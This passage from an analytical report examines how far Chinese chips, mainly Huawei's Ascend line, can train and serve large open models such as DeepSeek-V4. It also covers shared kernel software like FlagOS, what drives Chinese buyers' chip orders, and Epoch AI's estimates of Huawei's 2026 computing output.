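That account also contains clearer evidence of co-design than anything DeepSeek has published about V4. China Telecom's engineers write that the 910C is strong at matrix multiplication but has weaker Vector cores and memory bandwidth. Each extra layer adds small operations, such as normalising numbers and choosing experts, that leave the Cube cores idle. The engineers therefore compared 60-layer and 45-layer versions of the 285-billion-parameter model. The 45-layer version sends each token to eight larger experts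 instead of six smaller ones, which keeps the total and active parameter counts about the same.

The shallower version trained about 10% faster. In inference, it processed 20% more prompt tokens and generated 11% more output in the same time. *Pangu Ultra MoE* had earlier reported a simulation in which a 61-layer design trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical 66-layer one. But the comparisons don't show whether a wider, shallower model would also be the better choice on Nvidia's chips.

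The abstract of China Telecom's paper presents a 4.68-fold gain in prefill throughput from sparse attention as a measurement, but the figure comes from a Huawei simulator, and the engineers warn that real systems may perform worse.

Other developers also say they have trained models on Chinese hardware. Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator with about 16 billion parameters, from start to finish on Ascend servers. The speech and language company iFlytek says it trained its Spark X1 reasoning model on Chinese computing hardware. In these announcements, the companies give much less detail about the training runs than Huawei and China Telecom do.

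*JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-to-image model trained on a Chinese alternative to Ascend, Sugon's K100 accelerators. The model is meant to run on people's own devices. The accelerators used for training had a combined speed of about 80 petaflops, roughly a quarter of the figure for one CloudMatrix384, although the two figures may be for different number formats. A run of this size gives little evidence about whether thousands of chips can work together for weeks.

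### Post-training DeepSeek-V4 on the 910C

In June 2026 Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen, including the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, trained a DeepSeek model on Ascend chips, but only in the shorter post-training stage. They post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on a cluster of at least 1,000 Huawei chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) cites a social media post by the Shenzhen government for this.

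*Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) gives the number as 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, which could mean 1,000 chips or 1,000 dies. *SLAI T-Rex*, the institute's technical report on the project, counts devices with 64 gigabytes of memory, which is what one die of a 910C has. If the government counted the same way, 1,000 devices would be 500 two-die chips.

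The training was "full-parameter", meaning it could change every weight in the model. This is a much better test of the hardware than freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, because that method avoids most of the memory needed for gradients and their running averages.

The institute wanted V4 to get better at operations research, the mathematics of planning problems such as scheduling and transport. The engineers first trained the model on texts from the field, then on worked examples drawn from a set of about 10,000. V4-Pro's average score on four benchmarks rose from 70.2% to 77.3%.

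The system reached only 11.67% of the chips' peak speed with the publicly available training recipe, but the engineers raised this to 34.22%. At first, communication took up 52% of the time the devices spent running kernels. Most of that communication was combining partial results and gradients, and passing data between groups of layers. Traffic between experts made up only 14.5% of communication time because the supernode's network is fast.

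DeepSeek's own training schedule was a poor fit for this hardware. The schedule it used for V3 overlaps expert traffic with computation, which was valuable on the H800. The engineers in Shenzhen considered a later version and rejected it because expert traffic was no longer the main bottleneck and each device would have had to hold two parts of the model at once. Their runs already used up to 54.6 of each device's 64 gigabytes of memory.

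The backward pass of sparse attention was the slowest operation, taking 17% of the computing time. The device spent most of that time moving data and calculating addresses. Neighbouring tokens select almost the same cache entries, but the original kernel fetched those entries again for each token. The engineers used an AI agent to rewrite the kernel so that several tokens share one fetch, which made it 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast. Even with this speedup, the backward pass will probably still take a large share of the computing time on the 910C.

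The project falls well short of pre-training. The engineers started from DeepSeek's finished weights, so the model could already handle language, mathematics and programming. The stability test in *SLAI T-Rex* used the smaller V4-Flash on 128 devices and ran for 800 steps without a skipped step or an invalid number. Each step used 128 texts of up to 8,192 tokens, for a total of at most 840 million tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about 40,000 times as many.

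Post-training also changes the weights in smaller steps, which makes training less likely to become unstable. The learning rate, which controls the size of each step, peaked at 0.000005 in one V4-Flash experiment, compared with 0.0001 for Pangu Ultra. The project is good evidence that Ascend can run V4's backward pass at trillion-parameter scale, but not that a cluster could train such a model from random weights for months.

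### The reported plan to train V5

DeepSeek plans to pre-train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to Cailian Press's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), a news agency report of 3 November that cites several unnamed people in the supply chain. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) probably summarises the same report, which it credits to the financial newspaper STAR Market Daily. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the Ascend 950 would be the core training hardware and that the training could take place in 2027.

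This is weaker evidence than the published reports on Pangu, Xing 4 and the V4 project. Suppliers may well know about chip orders, but they are less likely to know whether DeepSeek's trial runs have succeeded. DeepSeek could also begin training on Ascend and then return to Nvidia, as it reportedly did with R2. The production code DeepSeek released on 1 December is for inference, so it neither confirms nor rules out the plan.

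Conditions are better than in early 2025, though. The Ascend 950 can multiply in FP8, so DeepSeek could keep more of its existing training method. Its engineers have spent months writing software for the chip, including a compiler and communication library that they could also use in training. But the attention speeds DeepSeek has published for the 950 cover only prefill and decode. Training V5 on the 950 would require equally good kernels for the backward pass and a cluster far larger than the 128-chip supernodes DeepSeek uses to serve its models.

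Cailian Press writes that success would show for the first time that a top Chinese model can be pre-trained on Chinese computing power. It would be a first only for a top model, since Huawei and China Telecom have already pre-trained large models on Ascend. V5 would be a harder test because DeepSeek has to compete with labs that use better chips, and a long delay would hurt it more than it would hurt a state-owned operator. Even if DeepSeek announces that it trained V5 on Ascend, the share of the work done on those chips will matter, because "core training hardware" could still leave the preliminary experiments or the post-training to Nvidia chips.

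## Whether open models coordinate China's labs and chipmakers

Huawei and DeepSeek have worked together directly, so their example can't show whether open-weight models also coordinate firms that have no agreement with each other. Some Chinese commentators believe the models do. Chu quotes one, Huang Haifeng, who describes DeepSeek's service on Ascend as "driving Chinese chip adoption through those models". On this view, a published model works as a common specification. Chipmakers build for it, programmers fill in the missing software, and customers buy the chips that run it.

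The claim has four parts, and any of them could be true without the others:

- Chipmakers build their products around number formats and operations that open models introduced.
- New open models come with day-0 support on several makes of Chinese chip.
- Shared software lets programmers write an operation once and run it on several makes of chip.
- Buyers choose chips according to which open models run on them.

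### What a chipmaker can do without the lab

A chipmaker needs the lab's permission to run a closed model, and usually help from its engineers. Leading labs used to set up a separate team for each make of chip and sometimes had to host the chipmaker's staff or send their own, as Lin Yonghua of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) told 高 (2026), in *AI·具身会客厅|对话智源研究院副院长林咏华*.

With an open model, a chipmaker's engineers can do most of the work alone:

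1. The configuration file lists the model's dimensions, from which they calculate how much memory it needs and how to divide it among chips.
2. The reference code defines every operation, so they can find out which ones their own library lacks and write those.
3. They run the same prompt on an Nvidia GPU and on their own chip, and compare the numbers after each layer. If the results first differ by more than rounding error in layer 12, the fault is probably in layer 12.
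4. They repeat the lab's published benchmarks to check that the converted model is still accurate.
5. If the licence allows it, they publish the converted weights and the code, and other owners of the same chip don't have to repeat the work.

Step 3 requires the real weights, not just a paper describing the architecture, because without them nobody can tell whether small errors will add up to wrong answers.

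Adapting chips to a new model could still take a lot of labor in early 2025. Yicai Global's *Chinese Chipmakers Race to Adapt Chips to DeepSeek Chatbot* reports that some chipmakers whose products were less compatible with CUDA had teams of more than 100 people spend over a month getting DeepSeek-V3 to run. Yang Jian, chief technology officer of the chipmaker MetaX, said that chatbots change every three or four months, so a company that adapts slowly makes no money.

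A shared software layer reduces this work. If five labs each release a model and eight chipmakers each adapt all five, that takes 40 projects. Connecting every model and every chip to the shared layer takes 13 connections, plus whatever tuning each pair still requires.

None of this depends on a relationship with the lab. In October 2024, before DeepSeek became famous, the Chinese open-source group DeepLink published dlinfer, which connects Chinese chips to software for serving language models. Its list of models that worked on Huawei's Ascend chips included Llama 3 from Meta and Mixtral from the French company Mistral, though neither company had any obvious reason to help Huawei.

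Open weights alone can't explain day-0 support for a new architecture, though, unless an earlier public version already had the same design.

### Operations spread faster than number formats

Open models have influenced which kernels Chinese programmers write. BAAI leads FlagOS, which provides shared software for many makes of AI chip. Version 2.2, from 30 September 2026, includes kernels for DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention and KDA, a type of attention that the Beijing lab Moonshot devised for its Kimi models, according to 中华网's *智源众智FlagOS 2.2让前沿模型与多元算力协同演进* (2026). It also has eight new fused kernels for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

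Labs also copy each other's published designs, which reduces the number of operations a chipmaker has to support. DeepSeek used mHC in V4, and SenseTime's Loop-9B uses a two-stream form of it. China Telecom has added FlagOS kernels for mHC to its training software.

Another example is GLM-5, a roughly 750-billion-parameter model from the Beijing lab Zhipu. Like DeepSeek-V3.2, it uses sparse attention with an indexer. *GLM-5* (2026) describes three fused kernels for running it on Ascend. One scores the tokens and selects the highest-scoring ones, another overlaps the selection with the attention calculation, and the third combines 13 small preparatory operations. A chipmaker that already has fast kernels for DeepSeek's sparse attention can probably reuse much of that code for GLM-5.

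There is much less evidence that open models determine what chipmakers build into their circuits. Even the UE8M0 format in DeepSeek-V3.1 came from an international standard. For the chips in use in 2026, engineers usually converted the model to suit the chip:

| Model | Published or original format | Format used on Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 on Ascend | Not stated in the Ascend chapter | INT4 for the experts, INT8 for most of the rest |
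| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in FlagOS | Mixed 4-bit and 8-bit | BF16 or FP8 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T in FlagOS | BF16 and FP8 | INT8 |

Conversion can increase the memory a model needs. V4-Flash takes up about 570 gigabytes in BF16, more than eight chips with 64 gigabytes each can hold. 环球网's *智源 FlagOS 完成 DeepSeek V4 多芯片适配* reports that FlagOS had to find a new way of splitting the model to run it on more than eight chips. China AI Dispatch's *The Stack* marks only the Moore Threads version as FP8, which suggests that most of the others ran in BF16. Chips running the model in BF16 gained nothing from the 4-bit format that DeepSeek had chosen and needed several times as much memory.

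Hardware also influences model design. In *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen (2026) cites Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, who says labs increasingly design around the operations, memory and connections of Chinese chips. MiniMax, a Shanghai lab, may be an example. Its founder, Yan Junjie, said the team redesigned the whole system because a shortage of computing power was the biggest constraint on its M4 model. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, report that M4's sparse attention uses only about 0.2% of the data and that the system uses solid-state drives in the computation. But both measures would also save resources on Nvidia's chips.

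So the first part of the claim is right about kernels but remains unproven for circuits. The next generation of chips will be a better test, since their designers could study DeepSeek's models from the beginning.

### Who supported which model, and when

Day-0 announcements have become common. They come from Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren, Enflame, Iluvatar CoreX, Tsingmicro, Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin and Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists eight Chinese chipmakers for DeepSeek-V4. 钛媒体's *阿里巴巴开源Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B，众智FlagOS社区同步完成多芯片适配* also lists eight for Alibaba's largest open model, plus Nvidia.

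| Date | Model | Chinese chipmakers named | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon | Launch-day announcements, with kernels from DeepSeek |
| February 2026 | Zhipu GLM-5 | Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX, Kunlunxin, Enflame | Technical description for Huawei only; timing not stated |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads; for V4-Flash only, MetaX, Kunlunxin, T-Head, Iluvatar CoreX | Huawei benchmarks, Cambricon code, ready-made packages for Moore Threads |
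| June 2026 | Zhipu GLM-5.2 | MetaX | Announcement |
| August 2026 | Alibaba Qwen3.8-2.4T | Huawei, Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX, Kunlunxin, Enflame, T-Head, Tsingmicro | FlagOS announcement, including accuracy checks |
| November 2026 | SenseTime Loop-9B | Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX, Kunlunxin, Biren | Announcements |
| December 2026 | MiniMax M4 | Huawei | Talk by a Huawei engineer at a MiniMax event |

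The chipmakers Huawei, Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX and Kunlunxin all appear in the rows for GLM-5, V4, Qwen3.8 and Loop-9B, which come from four labs. An alliance between Huawei and DeepSeek can't explain this overlap.

Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon announced launch-day support for V3.2-Exp seven months before V4, so TrendForce overstates the novelty when it calls V4 the first model that Chinese chips collectively supported at launch. TrendForce also says day-0 adaptation means that compatibility, performance tuning and stability tests are all complete, but most of the announcements don't include the measurements that would confirm this. Four of the eight makers supported only the smaller model.

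There are also fewer separate efforts than announcements. FlagOS adapted V4-Flash to chips from seven of TrendForce's eight Chinese chipmakers, while Cambricon, the eighth, made its own version with vLLM. Lin says that many chipmakers now just wait for FlagOS to finish the adaptation and for the lab to release the model, and then announce their support. This saves a lot of work, but it means that seven announcements may reflect the work of one team.

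FlagOS also combines private cooperation with open code. It could hardly be ready on release day without early access to the model. A lab that shares its unreleased model with FlagOS can get the model running on a dozen chips through one partner, and the chipmakers don't need their own agreements with the lab.

#### SenseTime's claim of more than ten chipmakers

SenseTime reported support from the largest number of chipmakers. It released the weights and code for Loop-9B on 17 November, according to TechNode's *SenseTime releases open-weight Loop-9B model that reuses layers for deeper computation* (2026), and said that more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported the model from launch. Chen's *Global Times* article repeats the figure and names seven of the chipmakers.

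At least two of the chipmakers confirmed that they had adapted SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B to their hardware. In 每日经济新闻's *沐曦股份完成日日新SenseNova Loop-9B模型Day 0适配* (2026), MetaX claims to be among the first Chinese platforms to have done so. The same outlet published Cambricon's announcement, *寒武纪完成商汤SenseNova Loop-9B适配* (2026), about an hour later. Neither article includes speed figures.

Loop-9B is easy to support in some respects. 中华网's *SenseNova Loop-9B 正式版* (2026) reports that the model's 4-bit weights take up about 4.9 gigabytes and that it can run in less than 10 gigabytes of memory. It therefore fits on a single chip, so engineers don't have to move data between chips fast enough, which is the hardest part of serving V4 or GLM-5.

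Its architecture is less conventional. The model stores 32 layers but runs 24 of them twice, for 56 layers of computation. Three out of every four layers use linear attention, which needs its own kernels. But chipmakers didn't necessarily need private information about any of this, because SenseTime had already published a preview with the same looped structure and form of mHC. Release-day support for the final version is therefore weaker evidence of advance cooperation than release-day support for V4 was.

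Zhipu gives stronger evidence of readiness than an announcement of "support", though it doesn't name the chipmakers. It says that before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash in August, it ran the model anonymously on a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips, which processed 62 trillion tokens. If that is accurate, the software could handle heavy traffic before launch.

The second part of the claim is well supported if it means that several Chinese chips can run a new open model on the day it comes out. It is known for very few combinations of chip and model whether they run fast enough for a commercial service. According to the text on FlagOS 2.2, day-0 support is a measure of response speed, and service performance still needs testing under each customer's workload.

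### FlagOS and dlinfer

Chinese developers have tried two ways of supporting many chips with one piece of software. One shares only the interface across chips, and the other also shares the kernels.

dlinfer shares the interface. It defines a standard set of operations, such as attention, at roughly the level of detail that serving frameworks and chipmakers already use. When a framework requests an operation, dlinfer translates the request and passes it to the chipmaker's own kernel. It can also pass a whole graph of operations to the chipmaker's compiler. The interface fixes the dimensions of the data but leaves its arrangement in memory open, because chipmakers prefer different arrangements. The kernels can therefore be as fast as the chipmaker can make them, but every chipmaker still has to write its own. In the version from October 2024, support for MetaX wasn't yet public and support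 for Cambricon was still in development.

FlagOS tries to share the kernels too. According to FlagOS's documentation, its library FlagGems is written in Triton, an open-source kernel language that OpenAI released in 2021, and its compiler FlagTree translates the kernels for different chips. Plug-ins connect the library and compiler to popular frameworks. In the plug-in for one training library, a manager checks which versions of an operation are available and chooses among the FlagOS kernel, the chipmaker's own kernel and a generic one from PyTorch. If one fails, the manager can switch to another, so a chip whose own library lacks some kernels can still run the whole model.

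Lin says a chipmaker needs one or two engineers and two to three weeks to connect its chips to a major framework in this way, after which the FlagOS community keeps up with new versions. This suggests a large saving over the 100-person teams of early 2025, though the two aren't directly comparable because those teams had to adapt and tune a whole model. Chi and Xu report that FlagOS now covers 35 chips from 21 makers. It has adapted new models to as many as 12 chips within a day.

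It is harder to establish how fast shared kernels run. The best evidence comes from KernelGen, a FlagOS tool that generates kernels automatically. In one quarter it produced 765 kernels, of which 416 (54%) both gave accurate results on at least five Chinese chips and reached at least 80% of the speed of the corresponding native kernels. This suggests that a programmer can often write one kernel for several makers' chips, but a model may use dozens of kernels, and one slow kernel can delay a whole layer.

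Tuning for each chip still brings large gains:

| Model and chip | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on T-Head's 810E | Decode tokens per second per request, 24 requests at a time | about 69 | about 126 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Nvidia's H100 | Decode tokens per second per request, 32 requests at a time | about 161 | about 193 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash on the Ascend 910B | Total tokens per second, including cached input | 8,520 | 17,360 |

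The first two rows are calculated from the increases FlagOS published, 83% on the 810E and 20% on the H100. The setups differ, so the rows don't show which chip is better, but they fit the idea that shared software helps most on chips whose own software is least mature.

All these figures come from the FlagOS project itself, and FlagOS covers only part of the industry. DeepSeek publishes its most important kernels in TileLang or chip-specific code instead of Triton. SenseTime's announcement about its Seko models describes its own video-generation framework, LightX2V, which has a plug-in mode for Cambricon and other Chinese chips, although FlagOS has since written a plug-in for LightX2V too. Huawei has contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM that its engineer Hu Ting compared to a universal socket. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute,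 still considers chip architectures and software relatively closed and says moving a model between platforms is costly.

Shared software therefore lets one implementation work on several makers' chips, which supports the third part of the claim, but often with some loss of speed. For the heaviest workloads, labs and chipmakers still write separate code for each chip.

### What buyers choose by

If open models determined which chips customers bought, large orders should follow successful launches, and buyers should give model support as a reason. Some evidence supports this. China AI Dispatch linked V4's launch on Ascend to reports that ByteDance had booked half of the Ascend 950 production line and that Alibaba and Tencent were each taking hundreds of thousands of chips. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) reports that DeepSeek ordered 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a data centre in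 Inner Mongolia, at an estimated cost of $2.56 billion.

DeepSeek wrote much of the software for running its own model on that chip, so it would have had the same reason to order the chip if the model had been closed. An order from a buyer with no stake in the model would be a better test of whether open models coordinate labs and chipmakers.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the most important such buyer, but the timing of its planned purchases doesn't fit this account well. Four months before V4, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans to purchase $5.6 billion worth of Huawei's Ascend* (December 2025) reported that the company planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan on Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. The sources attributed the plan to the halt in H20 supplies and the rapid growth in use of ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, and its cloud service, Volcano Engine.

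Doubao runs on ByteDance's own models, whose main versions are closed. ByteDance's engineers have the weights and can adapt them to any chip without waiting for another company to publish a model. Open models may still matter to ByteDance indirectly. Volcano Engine's customers also use them, and kernels written for an open mixture-of-experts model can help a closed one with a similar design. ByteDance also has its own open series, Seed-OSS, which it says it has pre-trained on Chinese chips. But nothing in the reports suggests that compatibility with open models decided the order.

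Other explanations for ByteDance's purchases have more direct support:

- **Policy.** The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* attributes the company's turn to Chinese chips to geopolitical risk and Beijing's push for domestic semiconductors.
- **Price and availability.** Liu (2026), in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance's AI billions?*, reports that ByteDance bought tens of thousands of processors from Iluvatar CoreX "at a favourable price" and was talking to other small suppliers. Chen (2026), in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*, puts the planned purchase at 50,000 or more inference chips.
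- **Ease of programming.** Zuhair, in *Huawei's Ascend 950PR AI Chip Just Won Over Chinese Customers*, cites a Reuters report that technology firms were happier with the 950PR because it was more compatible with CUDA and responded faster. Huawei had added a programming model with thread blocks and other features that CUDA programmers already know.

CUDA compatibility is especially hard to reconcile with the claim that open models coordinate China's labs and chipmakers. It makes every model, open or closed, easier to move to Chinese chips, and it appeals to companies with a lot of their own code.

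Chinese buyers also still want Nvidia's chips. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that by October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of these cards, worth over $35 billion. The RTX PRO 5500 is a workstation card that complies with US export rules. The three companies want it mainly for inference, the task for which open models have the best support on Chinese chips. One source expected Nvidia to deliver only 5% to 10% of the orders. The 3 million figure is probably inflated, because customers who expect a shortage may order more than they need. Even so, companies that chose chips mainly for their support of Chinese open models would have little reason to order Nvidia cards in such short supply.

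The argument for open models is stronger for companies that already own Chinese chips. Lin notes that firms write off AI hardware over about five years, while new models come out every month. A chip that can't run the next model loses much of its value. If owners can count on a community to adapt each new open model to their chips, even an old 910B remains useful, and buying a Chinese chip becomes less risky. This is a plausible reason to buy, but surveys or tenders that mention it would be much better evidence than plausibility alone.

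The fourth part is therefore the weakest. Open models make Chinese chips more useful, but government policy, price and the shortage of alternatives better explain the large orders.

### Whether the state does the coordinating

Government pressure could explain much of the apparent coordination. Beijing restricts imports of Nvidia's chips and reportedly encouraged DeepSeek to adopt Ascend. State-owned companies can go further and name the chip in a tender, which prevents open models from influencing the choice. China Mobile's purchasing plan for 2026–2027, for example, specifies 776 Ascend nodes, according to China AI Dispatch.

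Some of the cooperation that looks spontaneous runs through bodies set up to organise it. In July 2025 Huawei's Ascend division helped found the Model-Chips Ecosystem Innovation Alliance. Tech Wire Asia lists among the alliance's members StepFun, a lab that publishes open models, and the chipmakers MetaX, Biren, Enflame, Iluvatar CoreX, Cambricon and Moore Threads. BAAI, which leads FlagOS, was founded with government support.

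But an engineer at Hygon can work out which attention kernel to write next from published models, not from an instruction to use Chinese chips. Published models also let a state-backed project check its work in public and distribute the result to anyone. State pressure alone would be hard to accept as the explanation for adapting Llama and Mixtral, since neither model is Chinese, and FlagOS also supports Nvidia's GPUs and Apple's M5 Pro. The state seems to supply much of the motive and some of the money, while open models supply a shared technical target. Neither would have produced the same result alone. Without state pressure and export controls, most Chinese labs would probably have stayed on Nvidia and released models that were just as open.

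### Whether it is only Huawei and DeepSeek

Another explanation is that the important cooperation is between two companies and the rest is publicity. DeepInfer supports only one Chinese chip, the Ascend 950, and a small Chinese chipmaker gets no tuned production code from that arrangement. Shan and Patel mention both external and internal pressure to build a fully Chinese system.

It does get the weights, and other people can then write the code. FlagOS had an optimised version of V4.1-Flash for T-Head's 810E by mid-October, before DeepSeek had released DeepInfer. Chu quotes the analyst Liu Dingding, who expects DeepSeek's published code to spare small teams from starting from scratch. That is true for teams with Ascend 950s. Teams with other chips may find DeepInfer's scheduling and memory management useful as an example, but the Ascend kernels depend on Cube and Vector cores that other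 chips don't have.

Almost every Chinese chipmaker can use public weights and shared software to provide basic support for open models, but the best performance comes from one lab and one chipmaker working closely together. Huawei can offer far more engineers for that work than its smaller rivals. If most users eventually need the best performance, open models could end up strengthening Huawei's position within China instead of helping the industry as a whole.

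### Benefits for Nvidia and AMD

Open models don't inherently favour Chinese chips. AMD has published a complete recipe for pre-training V4-Flash on its MI355X, including the configuration and benchmark scripts. FlagOS made V4.1-Flash faster on Nvidia's H100. In a test with many users and long prompts, China Telecom's 29-billion-parameter model decoded 26% faster with FlagOS's kernels than with Nvidia's. Chinese companies that already own Nvidia GPUs benefit from these speedups.

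The relative gain matters more for coordination within China. CUDA already had the tools and the programmers, so an open model adds little to Nvidia's advantage. A chipmaker such as Moore Threads or Kunlunxin gets a leading model that its customers want and its engineers can examine in detail, which it could hardly have obtained otherwise. Lin says the main obstacle to FlagOS is still that many Chinese developers depend on CUDA and don't know that alternatives work.

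Openness also limits how far any one chipmaker can tie customers to its products. Within days of V4's launch, V4-Flash was running on chips from seven Chinese makers and Nvidia. A company that starts with V4 on Ascend can later move the same weights to Hygon or back to Nvidia, provided it can get the chips. This supports the argument in Chen's article that customers are less likely to be locked in when a model runs on several platforms. China AI Dispatch took the opposite view after the launch, arguing that "You cannot un-design a model" and that V4's dependence on Huawei would be hard to reverse.

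## How much computing power China's chipmakers supply in 2026

An open model can run well on Chinese chips and still reach few users if there aren't enough chips. Huawei gives no breakdown of its shipments, so outsiders must estimate them. Epoch AI has made the most detailed estimate, based mainly on how much memory of each type Huawei can get and which of its chips that memory fits. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million in 2026.

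### From memory to H100-equivalents

Chips differ too much in speed to compare by count alone, so Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the 1,979 teraflops of Nvidia's H100. The Ascend 950 reaches about 1,000 teraflops. The 910C has no FP8 circuits, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed, roughly 780 teraflops, with the H100's 989.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of its memory | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
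|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, LPDDR-like memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | 1.5 million | | | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have about as much computing power as 23 million H100s, or nearly four H100s each. By this measure, Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

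The 950PR figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The 910C figure depends on a chain of assumptions about old stock:

1. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM, with 16 gigabytes each, before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, or 10.4 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. If one package in five failed, this used up 7.6 million stacks.
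3. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate.
4. HBM smuggled in 2025 spared enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative because it inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung's memory. The old memory stacks are too small and slow for the 950DT, which is why Huawei would keep making the 910C.

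Chips that use foreign memory account for 43% of Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents. Without them, Huawei's output would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over 2% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026.

### Why memory limits output

Huawei could get many more compute dies than it has HBM for. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Chinese factories could supply enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if there were enough HBM to go with them. It also points out that in trade talks China asked the US to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography tools or on access to TSMC.

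Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from raw wafer to finished package, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. At that pace, a chip that ships in December must have entered production by April.

HBM supply is harder to expand because CXMT has to convert ordinary memory production to HBM and learn to stack the dies reliably. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Most of the added supply will come in 2027, because the increase is gradual and a memory wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Without these two timing assumptions, the estimate for chips with Chinese HBM would be nearly a million 950DTs instead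 of 240,000.

Reports from the second half of 2026 support a low figure. *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026) relays a Bloomberg story in which a source expected shortages of memory and other parts to limit 950DT production to hundreds of thousands of units in 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume as of late November, although Huawei was shipping its own from an unnamed source. If that is right, either 240,000 is too high or Huawei has a supplier that outsiders don't know about. Smuggling can fill only part of the gap at a reasonable cost, since TrendForce reports that Chinese buyers pay several times the price elsewhere for HBM on the grey market.

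The 950PR uses slower memory for prefill, so half of the year's chips need no real HBM, and Huawei can save its HBM for the 950DT. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference, but they seem to have underestimated how much of the work Huawei could separate out and run on it.

Epoch AI also assumes that this year's 950DTs will be the 96-gigabyte version. That version probably has eight memory dies in each of its four stacks instead of twelve, with the same bandwidth. The same supply of memory dies would then be enough for 1.5 times as many chips, but each chip would have less room for weights and KV caches.

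### When chip performance becomes the limit

Epoch AI expects memory to become less of a problem by 2028, while the weakness of the chips themselves becomes more of one. Its projection counts only chips with Chinese HBM, so the gaps are much wider than the one for Huawei's total output:

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
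| Total computing power | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |

The last row is the product of the other two. The ratio of Huawei's memory to Nvidia's would be almost seven times as high, but most of that gain would be lost because Nvidia's chips provide more computing power per gigabyte. In 2028, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would be around a million H100-equivalents, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

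Huawei's chips improve slowly because SMIC cannot print transistors as densely as TSMC. TSMC fits about twice as many in the same area, and Epoch AI expects this gap to last until at least 2030. To double a chip's speed, Huawei has to use larger dies or put more of them in one package, and both increase the share of chips that fail. Huawei plans to stack compute dies, but not in Ascend chips before 2030.

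More high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would let Huawei supply more computing power, but only to a limited extent. In an optimistic scenario in which China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM by the end of 2030, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, or 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

### Huawei's own roadmap

Huawei's plans look better for how soon its chips will launch than for how many it will make. In September 2025 it scheduled the 960 chip for the end of 2027. A year later it split the 960 into two models and moved the launch up to the first quarter of 2027 for the 960DT and the third quarter for the 960PR, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

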